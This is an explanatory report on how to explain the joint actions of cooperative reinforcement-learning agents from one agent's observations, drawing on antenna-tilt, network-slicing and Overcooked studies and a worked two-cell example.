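# Explaining the joint actions of a team of reinforcement-learning agents from one agent's observations in networked systems

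## What does it mean to explain a team's joint action?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, programs that choose actions, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In a mobile network, a power grid or a traffic system, each agent can control one node, such as an antenna, a battery or a set of traffic lights. The team's joint action is the set of actions all the agents take at one time step. Explaining it means giving the reasons for those actions, for example why one antenna narrowed its coverage as its neighbour widened its own. This is harder than explaining a single program's decision, which is already difficult, because each agent may have access to only its own part of the system and all the agents receive one shared score for the outcome.

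*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) lists regulatory compliance, trust that matches a system's merits, debugging, and cooperation between people and machines as reasons for explaining multi-agent behaviour. It also lists partial observability and shifting dynamics among the obstacles to tracing causes. No paper appears to frame the problem in exactly the terms used here, as explaining a team's joint action from one agent's observations. The literature treats the parts of this problem separately, and many of the methods need records from the whole team.

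### From one agent to a team

In the single-agent case, the agent receives a description of the current state at each time step, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Many algorithms use a value function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. In large problems, a neural network represents the policy or the value function, as described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026). The rule is then a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell the reason for an action by reading them.

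The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine elements:

- a set of n agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
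- a reward function R(s, **a**), which returns one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each joint observation after a joint action has led to a new state;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The reward depends on the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), while agent i receives only its own observation oᵢ, usually a fragment of the state. Since one observation may omit something that mattered earlier, agent i's policy πᵢ generally takes its history hᵢ as input, the record of its own past actions and observations. The joint policy is then a product:

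π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The probability of a joint action is the product of each agent's probability of taking its part, given what that agent has observed. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state that this formula holds if the agents act independently and that a central controller needs a different one. Independence here means that the agents' actions are independent given their histories. Over a month of operation, two agents' actions can still be strongly correlated because the conditions they observe are correlated.

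A team of this kind, whose agents control different nodes, is sometimes called an "ensemble". Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for several models that work on the same decision. Pochelu, Petiton and Conche (2022), in *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control*, built ensembles of the second kind. They trained agents separately on one control task, a small power grid or an electric motor, and averaged their outputs into one action. Four agents together raised the accumulated reward by 46%. Explaining such an action means explaining how the agents' outputs were combined. In a network of antennas, each agent's action takes effect at its own node and is not averaged with the others.

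### What the agents have access to in training and in operation

Training and operation (researchers say "execution") need not give an agent the same information. Amato distinguishes three schemes.

| Scheme | What the learning algorithm may use | What an agent's action may depend on in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the shared reward | All agents' histories, through a central controller |
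| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Anything available, including the underlying state and the other agents' policies | The agent's own history |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's own history, action and observation, and the shared reward | The agent's own history |

Full centralisation gives the most information but scales badly, because the number of joint actions and joint observations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Full decentralisation treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato describes the mixed scheme as the most common, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) reports that it is the most common in current research and applications.

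The mixed scheme also makes explanation harder. The algorithm may have used the whole network's state to shape agent A's policy, but A does not receive that information when the policy runs. A can therefore act in a way that suits a neighbour whose situation it never observes. A log of everything A received and did may also lack the team's reward. Amato separates the agent from the learning algorithm because the algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, while the policies do not take the reward as an input and can run without one.

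### Antenna tilt

Remote electrical tilt (RET), the adjustment of an antenna's vertical beam angle from a distance, makes a good working case, because one cell's setting so plainly affects the next. A cell is the area that one antenna serves. Its downtilt is the angle of the beam below the horizontal. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the trade-off. A low downtilt covers a larger area with less capacity, since users receive a weaker signal; a high downtilt covers a smaller area with more capacity, at the risk of leaving holes in the coverage. (Sign conventions vary. In *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations* (2025) downtilts are negative angles.)

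Neighbouring cells complicate this. A user's connection is usually measured by the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the strength of the wanted signal divided by everything else the phone picks up. A cell that raises its beam may strengthen the wanted signal for its own distant users but also increase interference for users of neighbouring cells. It may also take users from those cells, because phones connect to the cell with the strongest signal. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, note that adjusting one cell in isolation may for these reasons degrade service in neighbouring cells.

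In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks*, Bouton, Farooq and colleagues at Ericsson (2021) treated the problem as a multi-agent one, with one agent per cell. Each agent observes four percentiles of the SINR of its own users and picks one of sixteen downtilts, from 0° to 15°. The common reward is the sum over all cells of the logarithm of average throughput. An agent doesn't observe its neighbour's tilt, so it detects the neighbour's interference only as poorer signal quality among its own users. The 27 cells of one deployment in the paper allow 16²⁷ joint actions, about 3 × 10³².

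Few published systems match the textbook scheme exactly, and the differences affect what one agent's observations can explain. Bouton and colleagues let neighbouring agents exchange messages before choosing their tilts, so the joint action no longer results from separate choices. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, included information from neighbouring cells in each agent's state and reward, and found significant gains over a similar method without that information. Vannella and colleagues run one policy separately in every cell and score each cell separately, so there is no shared reward to divide. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning* (2023), an agent can change its tilt only by −1°, 0° or +1°, and its observation includes its own antenna's current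 tilt and power.

### A network of two cells

From here on, this report uses a small invented example with two neighbouring cells, A and B. Each cell observes only its own load, which is either high or low, and can shrink, keep or expand its coverage. If the cells control coverage through antenna tilt, they shrink it by increasing the downtilt. Both follow the same policy of shrinking coverage when their load is high and expanding it when their load is low. Their loads tend to be opposite, as they might be if a crowd moved between a business district and a residential one.

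| A's load | B's load | Probability | Joint action under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.4 | A shrinks, B expands |
| Low | High | 0.4 | A expands, B shrinks |
| High | High | 0.1 | Both shrink |
| Low | Low | 0.1 | Both expand |

The shared reward is the percentage of users who are well served. Xu and colleagues use roughly the opposite measure, the outage probability, which is the share of users whose SINR falls below a threshold. The example needs rewards for two of the four load patterns.

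| Loads | A's action | B's action | Reward (% of users well served) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high, B low | Keep | Keep | 60 |
| A high, B low | Shrink | Keep | 55 |
| A high, B low | Keep | Expand | 65 |
| A high, B low | Shrink | Expand | 90 |
| Both high | Shrink | Shrink | 45 |
| Both high | Keep | Shrink | 55 |

In Dec-POMDP terms, the state is the pair of loads, and each agent observes one of them. There is a single time step, so histories and discounting do not matter. The policies are deterministic, so the loads determine the joint action. The table gives the reward that "keep" would have earned, even though neither policy ever chooses it. An operator watching a live network, by contrast, sees only the reward of the joint action the agents took, and has to get the other rows from a simulator, a fitted model or an experiment on paying customers.

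### Three questions about one joint action

Suppose A's load is high and B's is low. A shrinks, B expands, and 90% of users get good service. An operator who asks for an explanation may mean any of three things.

We can answer the question *Why did A shrink?* without referring to B. A's load was high, and its policy maps high load to "shrink". If the policy is a neural network, explaining the action takes more work, but the same sort of work as for a solitary agent. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) say in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one can study each member of a team independently with single-agent methods.

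To explain why cell A shrank while cell B expanded, we have to describe how their policies fit each other and how the situations that trigger these actions coincide. Explaining each cell's action separately leaves this out. In the example, the loads are usually opposite, and in a real network, training would also have adjusted each policy to the other's behavior. Neither fact appears in A's observation of its own load.

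An explanation that leaves out how the agents interact can miss the main reason for their actions. In one example from *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a user asks why two ground robots do not take certain actions in a given state. One variant of the method mentions in its answer that the robots must cooperate to remove an obstacle, and the other does not. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) had earlier set a broader task, in which explanations would cover the other agents' preferences and system-wide constraints that come from aims such as fairness.

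Decentralised execution also makes it harder to explain the order of tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that without a common clock, the agents' separate records may not show which of two tasks came first. Their method therefore uses "may" in its answers when the order is uncertain. For example, agents 2 and 4 complete task C after task A, and task B *may* also have to be completed before C.

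Working out who earned the 90% is a problem of credit assignment, the division of a shared reward among the agents that produced it. One approach uses Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over subgroups of the others. Another is value decomposition, which learns the team's value as a combination of one function per agent. Learning also depends on credit assignment. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "lazy agents", which receive the wrong credit, learn poor policies as a result and fail to work towards the team's goal.

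The outcome of a joint action is easily mistaken for one agent's reason for acting. An example is "A shrank because that gave 90% of users good service." A had no access to that figure or to B's load, on which it depended. At best, the sentence means that similar outcomes during training pushed A's policy towards shrinking under high load. That may well be true, but it needs evidence from training, which A's present observation cannot provide.

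### Kinds of explanation

Explanations also differ in scope and timing. Saulières reports both distinctions from earlier surveys but cautions that the field has no agreed taxonomy. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one situation, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. A built-in (or "intrinsic") explanation comes with a policy that people can read directly, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. A post hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the agent unchanged. A common post hoc method uses a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original policy. Saulières's own scheme sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action.

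The two cells have built-in explanations, since their entire policy fits in one sentence. That sentence explains why A shrank but not how to divide up the 90%. The division depends on the reward table, which cannot be worked out from the policies, however clear they are. Poupart and colleagues doubt that readable-by-design policies will work for larger teams, and they argue for post hoc analysis of the trained networks. Theirs is a position paper, and most of the multi-agent uses it lists are untested proposals.

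Researchers who study teams use the labels "local" and "global" loosely. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) classes a summary of a team's policy as global and answers to users' queries as local. Boggess and colleagues make the same distinction, but their summary is a diagram of which agents completed which tasks, and in what order, in a single episode. Their answer to a "when" question states conditions that hold across many simulated episodes. Neither explains one joint action at one time step, which is what the operator of the two cells asked for.

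"Local" also has a second, more confusing sense. A local observation is what one agent receives, but a local explanation covers one decision, whatever data it uses. An explanation of why A shrank and B expanded at noon is therefore local even if it draws on every record in the network. A complete description of A's policy is a global explanation of that agent, even if it uses only data from cell A.

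## How much of a joint action can one agent's observations reveal?

When A's load is high, anyone who knows A's policy can tell that A shrank its coverage. B's action is less certain, because it depends on a load that A does not observe. We can usually infer only a probability for each action B may have taken from A's observation.

### From one view to a probability distribution

Take an observer who has agent i's history hᵢ and wants to know what the other agents did. Write **a**₋ᵢ for the others' actions and **h**₋ᵢ for their histories, where "−i" means everyone except agent i. The calculation has three steps:

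1. List every combination of hidden histories **h**₋ᵢ that hᵢ does not rule out.
2. Weight each combination by its probability given hᵢ.
3. Apply the other agents' policies to each combination and add up the weighted results.

In symbols, with the sum running over the hidden histories and the product over every agent j except i:

P(**a**₋ᵢ | hᵢ) = Σ P(**h**₋ᵢ | hᵢ) × ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ)

The product is the formula for the joint policy with agent i left out. Agent i's action does not appear on the right-hand side because it depends only on hᵢ and chance, so it adds no information about the other agents beyond what hᵢ provides.

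In the two-cell network, the histories are just the loads. A's load is high with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When A's load is high, B's load is low with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. B expands when its own load is low and shrinks when it is high, so in these cases B expands with probability 0.8 and shrinks with probability 0.2.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before A's load is known, B is equally likely to expand or shrink, so its action has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know A's load is high, the best guess is that B expanded, which is right 80% of the time, and the entropy falls to about 0.72 bits.

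These figures are the upper limit for any explanation whose only information about the case at hand is A's load. A better algorithm cannot raise them, because its input is the same whether B expanded or shrank. The difference matters greatly to the operator because, when A's load is high, 90% of users get good service if B expands and 45% if B shrinks. The average of 81% matches neither outcome. An explainer that always reported "A shrank and B expanded" would be wrong about one time in five, and the operator could not tell from A's observation when it was wrong.

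The larger the team, the harder it is to infer the whole joint action correctly. Suppose one cell's observations could predict the action of each of six neighbours with 80% accuracy, with independent errors. All six predictions would be right only 26% of the time. For all 26 other cells in the deployment that Bouton and colleagues studied, this would fall to 0.3%.

### What raises the ceiling

The 80% figure applies only if the observer knows B's policy and how often each pair of loads occurs, neither of which is in A's observation. Without B's policy, the observer could not tell what B did even from B's exact load. If all the cells run the same policy, A's policy is enough; otherwise the observer needs B's policy or a record of B's behaviour. Working out how often each pair of loads occurs takes past records from both cells.

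A measurement of the neighbour helps further. Suppose A also receives a reading of B's load that is correct 90% of the time, regardless of A's own load. If A's load is high and the reading is "low", the probability that B expanded rises from 80% to 97%. Across all readings, the best guess is right 90% of the time, and the average entropy falls to about 0.36 bits. A single reading can still increase uncertainty. If A's load is high and the reading is also "high", the two observations point to different actions by B, and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits.

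A message from B with its exact load would remove all the uncertainty, because B's policy is deterministic. If B sometimes acted at random, as agents do when they explore, some uncertainty would remain until B reported its action.

A's past observations help more indirectly. Loads tend to change slowly, so a clue about B's load an hour ago still helps estimate its load now. If the interference among A's users jumped at that time, B had probably expanded, which means its load was low and may still be.

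An explainer can also have information that the agent lacked. It usually runs after the event, so it can use A's *next* observation, in which B's expansion may show up as interference or as users who have moved to B. It may also have the shared reward. In the two-cell network, the reward identifies B's action, since 90 means that B expanded and 45 means that B shrank. With dozens of cells, many joint actions could produce the same total.

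Such information helps describe what the team did, but it doesn't explain why A acted as it did. An explainer with B's log may state that B expanded, but not that A shrank because of it.

### What agents observe in real designs

Mobile-network designs differ considerably in what each agent observes. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks* (Perepu, Martins and colleagues, 2022) presents an early design in which agents learned to meet an operator's targets for three services: video calls, low-latency communication and connected devices. Each agent observed four numbers: its own service's performance indicator, the target for that indicator, the global reward and the number of users. It never observed the other agents' actions or individual rewards. Its action raised or lowered either the priority of the service's data packets or the maximum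 bit rate by one step.

The global reward does carry some information about the others. It is a weighted sum over the services,

G = ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + ρ₃r₃, with rⱼ = 1 − |oⱼ − gⱼ| / Δⱼ

where oⱼ is the service's indicator, gⱼ its target, Δⱼ a scaling factor and ρⱼ the weight that the operator gives the service. An observer who knows the weights and scaling factors can work out the agent's own term and subtract it from G. What remains is the combined score of the other two services. With weights of 1, a remainder of 1.4 could mean that both scored 0.7, or that one met its target exactly and the other scored 0.4. It certainly doesn't show which agent raised a priority. The agents in this design also used recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, so an explainer needs the sequence of observations and not just the latest four numbers.

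Mendo and colleagues included information about neighbouring cells in each antenna-tilt agent's state: the average congestion of the closest cells, weighted by how much their coverage overlapped with the agent's own cell, and an indicator of interference from the second-strongest cell. To measure the benefit, they trained a second version without the neighbour data and ran both versions and a rule-based expert system on 300 simulated episodes.

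| Average improvement after 20 steps | Expert system | Agents without neighbour data | Agents with neighbour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic with good coverage and quality | 16.3% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Traffic with good coverage | 13.3% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Traffic with good quality | 14.0% | 24.8% | 27.4% |

Neighbour data therefore added four percentage points to the main measure. The paper's text reports a 70% higher gain than without neighbour data, but its results table implies about 14%. The second version lacked neighbour data in both its state and its reward, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of observing more from the effect of training towards a different goal. The researchers suggest that signal quality improved so much even without neighbour data because SINR already includes interference from the neighbours.

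*Inter-Cell Slicing Resource Partitioning via Coordinated Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes a third design, which used messages. Network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, such as one for video and one for web traffic, and each cell must split its radio resources among them. An agent without coordination observed the throughput, load and number of active users of each slice in its own cell. The paper points out that an agent's reward also depends on its neighbours' states and actions, so an estimate from local data alone can be wrong and the agent may learn poorly.

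In the coordinated version, each cell sent its load per slice to its neighbours, and the receiving agent averaged the loads. Hu and colleagues report that sharing loads improved the distributed scheme, and that the coordinated agents also beat a centralised controller on delay and speed of learning. They chose the average to keep the model small, but averaging removes detail that an explainer could use. Two neighbours with loads of 90% and 10% produce the same average as two at 50%, although their agents would probably act differently. The messages also describe only loads, so an explainer still has to apply the neighbours' policies to infer their actions. Determining whether a particular message influenced the receiving agent's action requires separate methods for attributing influence.

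These experiments measured how well the agents ran the network. A neighbour's congestion figure can help an agent choose a better tilt even if nobody could reconstruct the neighbour's tilt from it.

### Policy graphs and the missing partner

The cooking game Overcooked-AI provides more direct evidence of what an explanation loses without information about other agents. Two agents prepare and deliver onion soup in a small kitchen, and both receive the same reward regardless of who did the work. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) trained a pair of agents for each of five kitchen layouts. In some layouts one agent could make soup alone, but in Random 0 a counter separates the agents and each side lacks something the other has, so they must pass items across.

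The agents observed both players' positions, directions and held objects, and any objects lying in the kitchen. To make these observations readable, the researchers converted each state into ten predicates, which are simple descriptions with a few possible values each. One predicate gives the object the agent is holding, and another gives the state of the pot. Six give the next move towards the onions, tomatoes, dishes, pot, serving counter and soup. The last two give the object the partner is holding and which of eight compass directions the partner is in.

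A policy graph records how often the agent took each action in each of these simplified states. The trained agents ran for 1,500 episodes per layout. Every combination of predicate values that occurred became a node, and every action became an arrow to the node that followed, labelled with its observed frequency. At one node, the agent holds a dish, the soup is ready and lies to the right, and the partner stands to the south. The agent moved right 80% of the time and tried to pick up an onion the other 20%, which had no effect because it was already holding the dish.

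Such a graph can answer simple questions. For "What will you do here?", the method looks up how often the agent took each action there. For example, an agent holding soup in front of the serving counter delivered it with the "interact" action 94% of the time. For "When do you do this?", the method lists the nodes where that action was the most frequent. For "Why didn't you go up?", it finds similar nodes where going up was the most frequent action and lists the predicates that differ. The researchers concede that this last list is arguably not an explanation in itself, though it may help a person find one.

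Domènech i Vila and colleagues tested whether the graphs captured the agents' behaviour by turning the graphs into surrogate agents. At each step, a surrogate converts the state into predicates, finds the matching node and picks an action from it. A "greedy" surrogate takes the most frequent action, and a "stochastic" one samples an action according to the recorded frequencies. The ten predicates allow more than 37 million combinations, most of which never occurred in the data. If a combination has no matching node, the surrogate uses a node that differs in one predicate, or acts at random if there is none.

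The researchers built four versions of each graph, each with a different set of predicates: one without the partner, one with the partner's held object, one with its direction, and one with both. They compared the surrogates with the original agents over 500 episodes. In most layouts the surrogates did not need information about the partner, although including its direction often made their scores higher or steadier. In the Random 0 layout, they needed the partner's direction to get good results. The greedy surrogate spent 30.6% of its steps in states missing from its graph when its only information about the partner was the held object, and almost none when it had the partner's direction instead.

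This loss arose because the description left the partner out, not because of partial observation, since the original agents could see their partners throughout. A graph without partner predicates merges situations that the agent treats differently and averages its actions over them, much as the calculation for cell A averages over B's possible loads. The study therefore shows what happens when an explainer omits the partner, but it does not test agents that cannot observe their partners.

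A surrogate can also score high without being faithful. In two layouts, the greedy surrogates scored higher than the agents they imitated, which means they behaved differently. In another layout, Random 1, the greedy surrogates failed, while the stochastic ones nearly matched the original agents. The researchers recommend stochastic graphs for explanations.

### How far the result generalises

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, repeated the comparison with more kinds of agent. One pair consisted of two reinforcement-learning agents that had trained together. In another, a reinforcement-learning agent had trained with an imitator, a program that had learned from recordings of human play. The table gives the change in reward when a surrogate replaced the original policy. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but only this reading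 fits its figures.)

| Layout and agent | Original reward | No partner predicate | Partner's held object | Partner's direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, trained with a learning agent | 387.9 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −7.8 | −3.9 |
| Simple, trained with the imitator | 251.3 | −61.0 | −34.7 | −25.3 | −7.4 |
| Random 0, trained with a learning agent | 395.0 | −19.8 | −15.8 | −11.9 | −19.8 |
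| Random 0, trained with the imitator | 108.0 | −108.0 | −108.0 | +0.6 | +8.6 |

In Random 0, the surrogate for the agent that had trained with the imitator lost its entire reward when the partner's direction was left out. The other agent's surrogate lost only 3% to 5% in the same kitchen, whichever predicates it had. So even when a layout forces agents to cooperate, an explanation may not need information about the partner. That also depends on how the agent learned to respond to its partner, which an explainer can't know without testing.

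Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also measured the graphs' uncertainty in bits. For the first agent in the table, adding both partner predicates cut the average uncertainty about its own next action from 1.68 to 1.43 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for picking one of the game's six actions at random. But uncertainty about the next state, once the action was known, rose from 0.44 to 1.02 bits. A fuller state description can change in more ways, and the partner causes some of those changes. A graph of one agent's behaviour represents the partner's choices only as chance in what happens next. It can therefore use information about the partner to explain the agent's action while leaving the partner's own action uncertain.

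### Intentions

A list of predicates shows the conditions under which an agent acts, but people usually explain actions by their goals. The 2024 paper therefore adds goals to the graph, and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) presents the method more compactly. A person first proposes a "desire", a set of states and the action that would fulfil it there, such as interacting with the serving counter while holding soup. The agent's "intention" in any state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire. The method calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all the paths through the graph that end with the desire fulfilled. Despite their names, both are statistics about behaviour and need no access to the agent's network or reward.

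The user also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. A lower threshold lets the method explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions it reports will go unfulfilled. At a threshold of 50% in Random 0, the agent that had trained with another learning agent had a reportable intention 77% of the time, with an average probability of fulfilment of 91%. Its partner had none, because it could not reach the pot or the serving counter and the list of desires covered only cooking and serving. Explaining the partner's half of the joint action would require adding a desire such as putting an onion on the counter.

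In one case from the 2025 paper, an agent in the Simple layout stood in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hands, yet its intention to serve the soup was only 50.5%. The automatic answers gave this figure and a likely route to the serving counter, but not the reason it was so low. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined the graph further and found that the agent often gave way because its partner, standing near the dishes, might be fetching one to serve the soup itself. An explanation that left out the partner's position would have made the agent look indecisive.

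The method can't assess an action that the agent never took during data collection, and the researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users. One agent's record also can't fully explain a delay that involves its partner. In Random 0, the agent trained with the imitator spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, and its intentions rose abruptly when its partner passed something over the counter. The agent's graph can show that the wait ended because an item arrived, but explaining why the partner took so long requires the partner's record.

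## How is an explanation built from one agent's observations?

Explaining A's own action takes much less information than reconstructing what the whole team did. A's observations, actions and policy show what triggers the action, and the rewards from training show how much reward A could expect from it. Most methods for explaining A's action come from research on single agents, so they treat A's teammates as part of the environment, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

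In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate an agent's behaviour (the action it takes) from the outcomes (what follows, such as the reward) and from predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often confused these three, producing explanations that can be misleading or wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) also separates the question "Why did the agent choose this action?" from "How did the action affect the outcome?"

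### Attributing the action to observed features

Feature attribution gives each observed value, or feature, a share of the responsibility for an action. Beechey and colleagues calculate these shares as Shapley values. They use the probability that the policy takes the action when an observer knows only some of the features. They reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one changes the probability. A feature's share is its average change over all the orders. The shares add up to the difference between the probability with all features known and the probability with none known.

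In the two-cell network, A shrinks with probability 0.5 if we don't know its load, and with probability 1 if we know the load is high. The load is A's only feature, so it gets the whole difference of 0.5. Now suppose A also receives an exact reading of B's load, but its policy ignores the reading. The calculation needs a rule for averaging over a load that the observer doesn't know, and Beechey and colleagues describe two common ones. One uses the unknown feature's overall distribution; the other uses its distribution given the known features. The results differ when A's load is high and B's is low:

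| | Overall distribution | Distribution given known features |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A shrinks, neither load known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A's load known | 1 | 1 |
| Only B's load known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both loads known | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of A's load** | **0.50** | **0.35** |
| **Share of B's load** | **0** | **0.15** |

The second rule assigns B's load 30% of the credit for an action that A would have taken whatever B's load was. The figure is correctly calculated, because a low load at B makes a high load at A more likely and so helps an observer predict that A will shrink. But an operator could easily take the figure as evidence that A responds to B. The first rule avoids this problem, but it combines feature values that may never occur together, and a neural network's output for such combinations may mean little.

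### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining network builds the attribution into the policy, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, used the form

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx + b

where x is the list of observed values. For each possible action, the network multiplies every observed value by a weight from θ(x) and adds up the products and a constant b. The total is the action's score. Each product is exactly what that feature contributed to the score. An ordinary neural network calculates the weights, which therefore change with the situation. A penalty during training discourages sharp changes between similar situations, since an explanation that reversed after a tiny change in signal strength would be of little use.

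Nowosadko and colleagues tested the policy in a simulated network with three base stations and three phones. The phones were the agents, and each could connect to a station, disconnect from one or do nothing. A phone observed 13 values: its connection status and signal-to-noise ratio for each station, its own service quality, and the number of connections and average service quality at each station. They trained one policy on data from all the phones for 2 million time steps, copied it to each phone and evaluated it for 30,000 steps. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The self-explaining policy did slightly worse than an ordinary deep network, but both did better than the best heuristic.

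In one decision to connect to station 1, that station's signal counted in favour, as expected. The phone's connection status with station 3 also counted in favour, which is harder to understand. The researchers suspect that the policy had learned a pattern from the two stations being close together. The weights don't show whether this is right, because the network that produces them is also opaque.

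The other phones appear in such an explanation only through the counts and averages at each station. For example, a larger number of phones at station 3 contributed, on average, to a phone's decision to disconnect from station 1, which surprised the researchers. A count doesn't show which phones connected or why. Although the phones shared a policy and a network, they acted independently, so the study explains their decisions separately.

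Nowosadko and colleagues also summarised many decisions and compared the summaries with post hoc attributions. A summary that grouped similar patterns of weights mostly agreed with the post hoc methods on whether a feature counted for or against an action, but not on how much. A simple average of the contributions was positive for every feature and disagreed with the post hoc methods. In a later conference version, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra report that the summaries correlate strongly with two of the post hoc methods. The disagreements don't show which method is wrong, because post hoc attributions also include a feature's influence on the weights, which the summaries leave out.

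### Rules over readable conditions

An operator may prefer a sentence to a list of 13 contributions. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a way for robots to describe their policies and answer questions about them, and applied it to several types of controller, including deep reinforcement learning. The method, autonomous policy explanation, works roughly as follows:

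1. Record the agent's states and actions.
2. Convert each state into predicates, such as "load is high" or "interference is low".
3. For a question such as "When do you shrink?", collect every combination of predicates in which the agent took that action.
4. Reduce these combinations to a short logical expression and put it into a sentence template.

Suppose A's log also contained its interference level, and A shrank under high load whether interference was high or low. The fourth step would drop interference from the explanation and leave "I shrink when my load is high." Domènech i Vila and colleagues use policy graphs to answer similar questions from recorded frequencies.

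The method has some practical limits, which Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) set out to remove in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. The computation needed to reduce the expression grows exponentially with the number of predicates. The same condition can appear under several actions. If an agent has taken an action in every possible combination of predicates, the expression reduces to "always", which explains nothing. For this reason, the method produced no explanation in two of the three standard control tasks the researchers tried.

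The thesis *Explainable AI for Multi-Agent Control Problem* generates explanations of coordinated antenna-tilt agents' policies from observations and actions. Its abstract describes the explanations as clear and robust in both single-agent and multi-agent settings but gives no figures. The thesis separately analyses the values that the agents learned for interactions with their neighbours. Coordination makes rules based only on a cell's own observations less dependable. In the design by Bouton and colleagues, neighbours exchange messages before choosing their tilts, so a cell may observe the same signal quality twice and choose different tilts. A rule whose predicates cover only the cell's own observations would then hold only some of the time, and would omit the coordination that explains the exceptions.

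### How well do the rules match antenna agents?

Terra and colleagues replaced the logical reduction with clustering. Their method groups similar states, keeps the most frequent ones in each group and reports the conditions these states share. It uses a language model to translate the user's question into a database query, but a fixed template to write the answer, because the language models they tried for this step left out some of the data.

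Both methods were tested on a simulated network of seven base stations and 10,000 phones. Each antenna's agent observed interference, SINR, signal strength, throughput and its current tilt, and could raise or lower the beam by 1° or leave it unchanged. The seven agents acted independently but shared one policy. The clustering method's answer to "When will you uptilt?" included cases with low throughput, interference below medium, and signal strength and SINR between low and medium. This makes sense for a single cell, because its users need a stronger signal and interference isn't yet severe. The neighbouring antennas' tilts affect the answer only through measurements such as interference.

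To check the explanations, the researchers converted them into rules, compared the rules' choices with the recorded actions, and then let the rules control the antennas. The F1 score in the table also reflects how well the rules match the less common actions.

| Policy | Levels per feature | Recorded actions matched | F1 score | Total reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from autonomous policy explanation | 2 | 72.0% | 60.2% | 10.54 |
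| Rules from clustering | 2 | 70.4% | 59.3% | 10.88 |
| Rules from clustering, tuned for F1 | 6 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 10.10 |
| Original agents | – | – | – | 11.08 |

The six-level rules imitated the agents best but earned 9% less reward than the agents. The cruder rules from clustering earned only 2% less, and slightly improved the part of the reward that measures coverage. So these rules, like the policy-graph surrogates, can earn a high reward without describing the original policy accurately. Conversely, in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the clustering rules matched 73% of the recorded actions but earned only 17% of the highest total reward, because a few mistakes at critical moments end the attempt.

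These scores count each antenna's actions separately. Even the best rules differed from the agent's action about one time in five. If the errors were independent across the seven antennas, the rules would match the joint action only 21% of the time.

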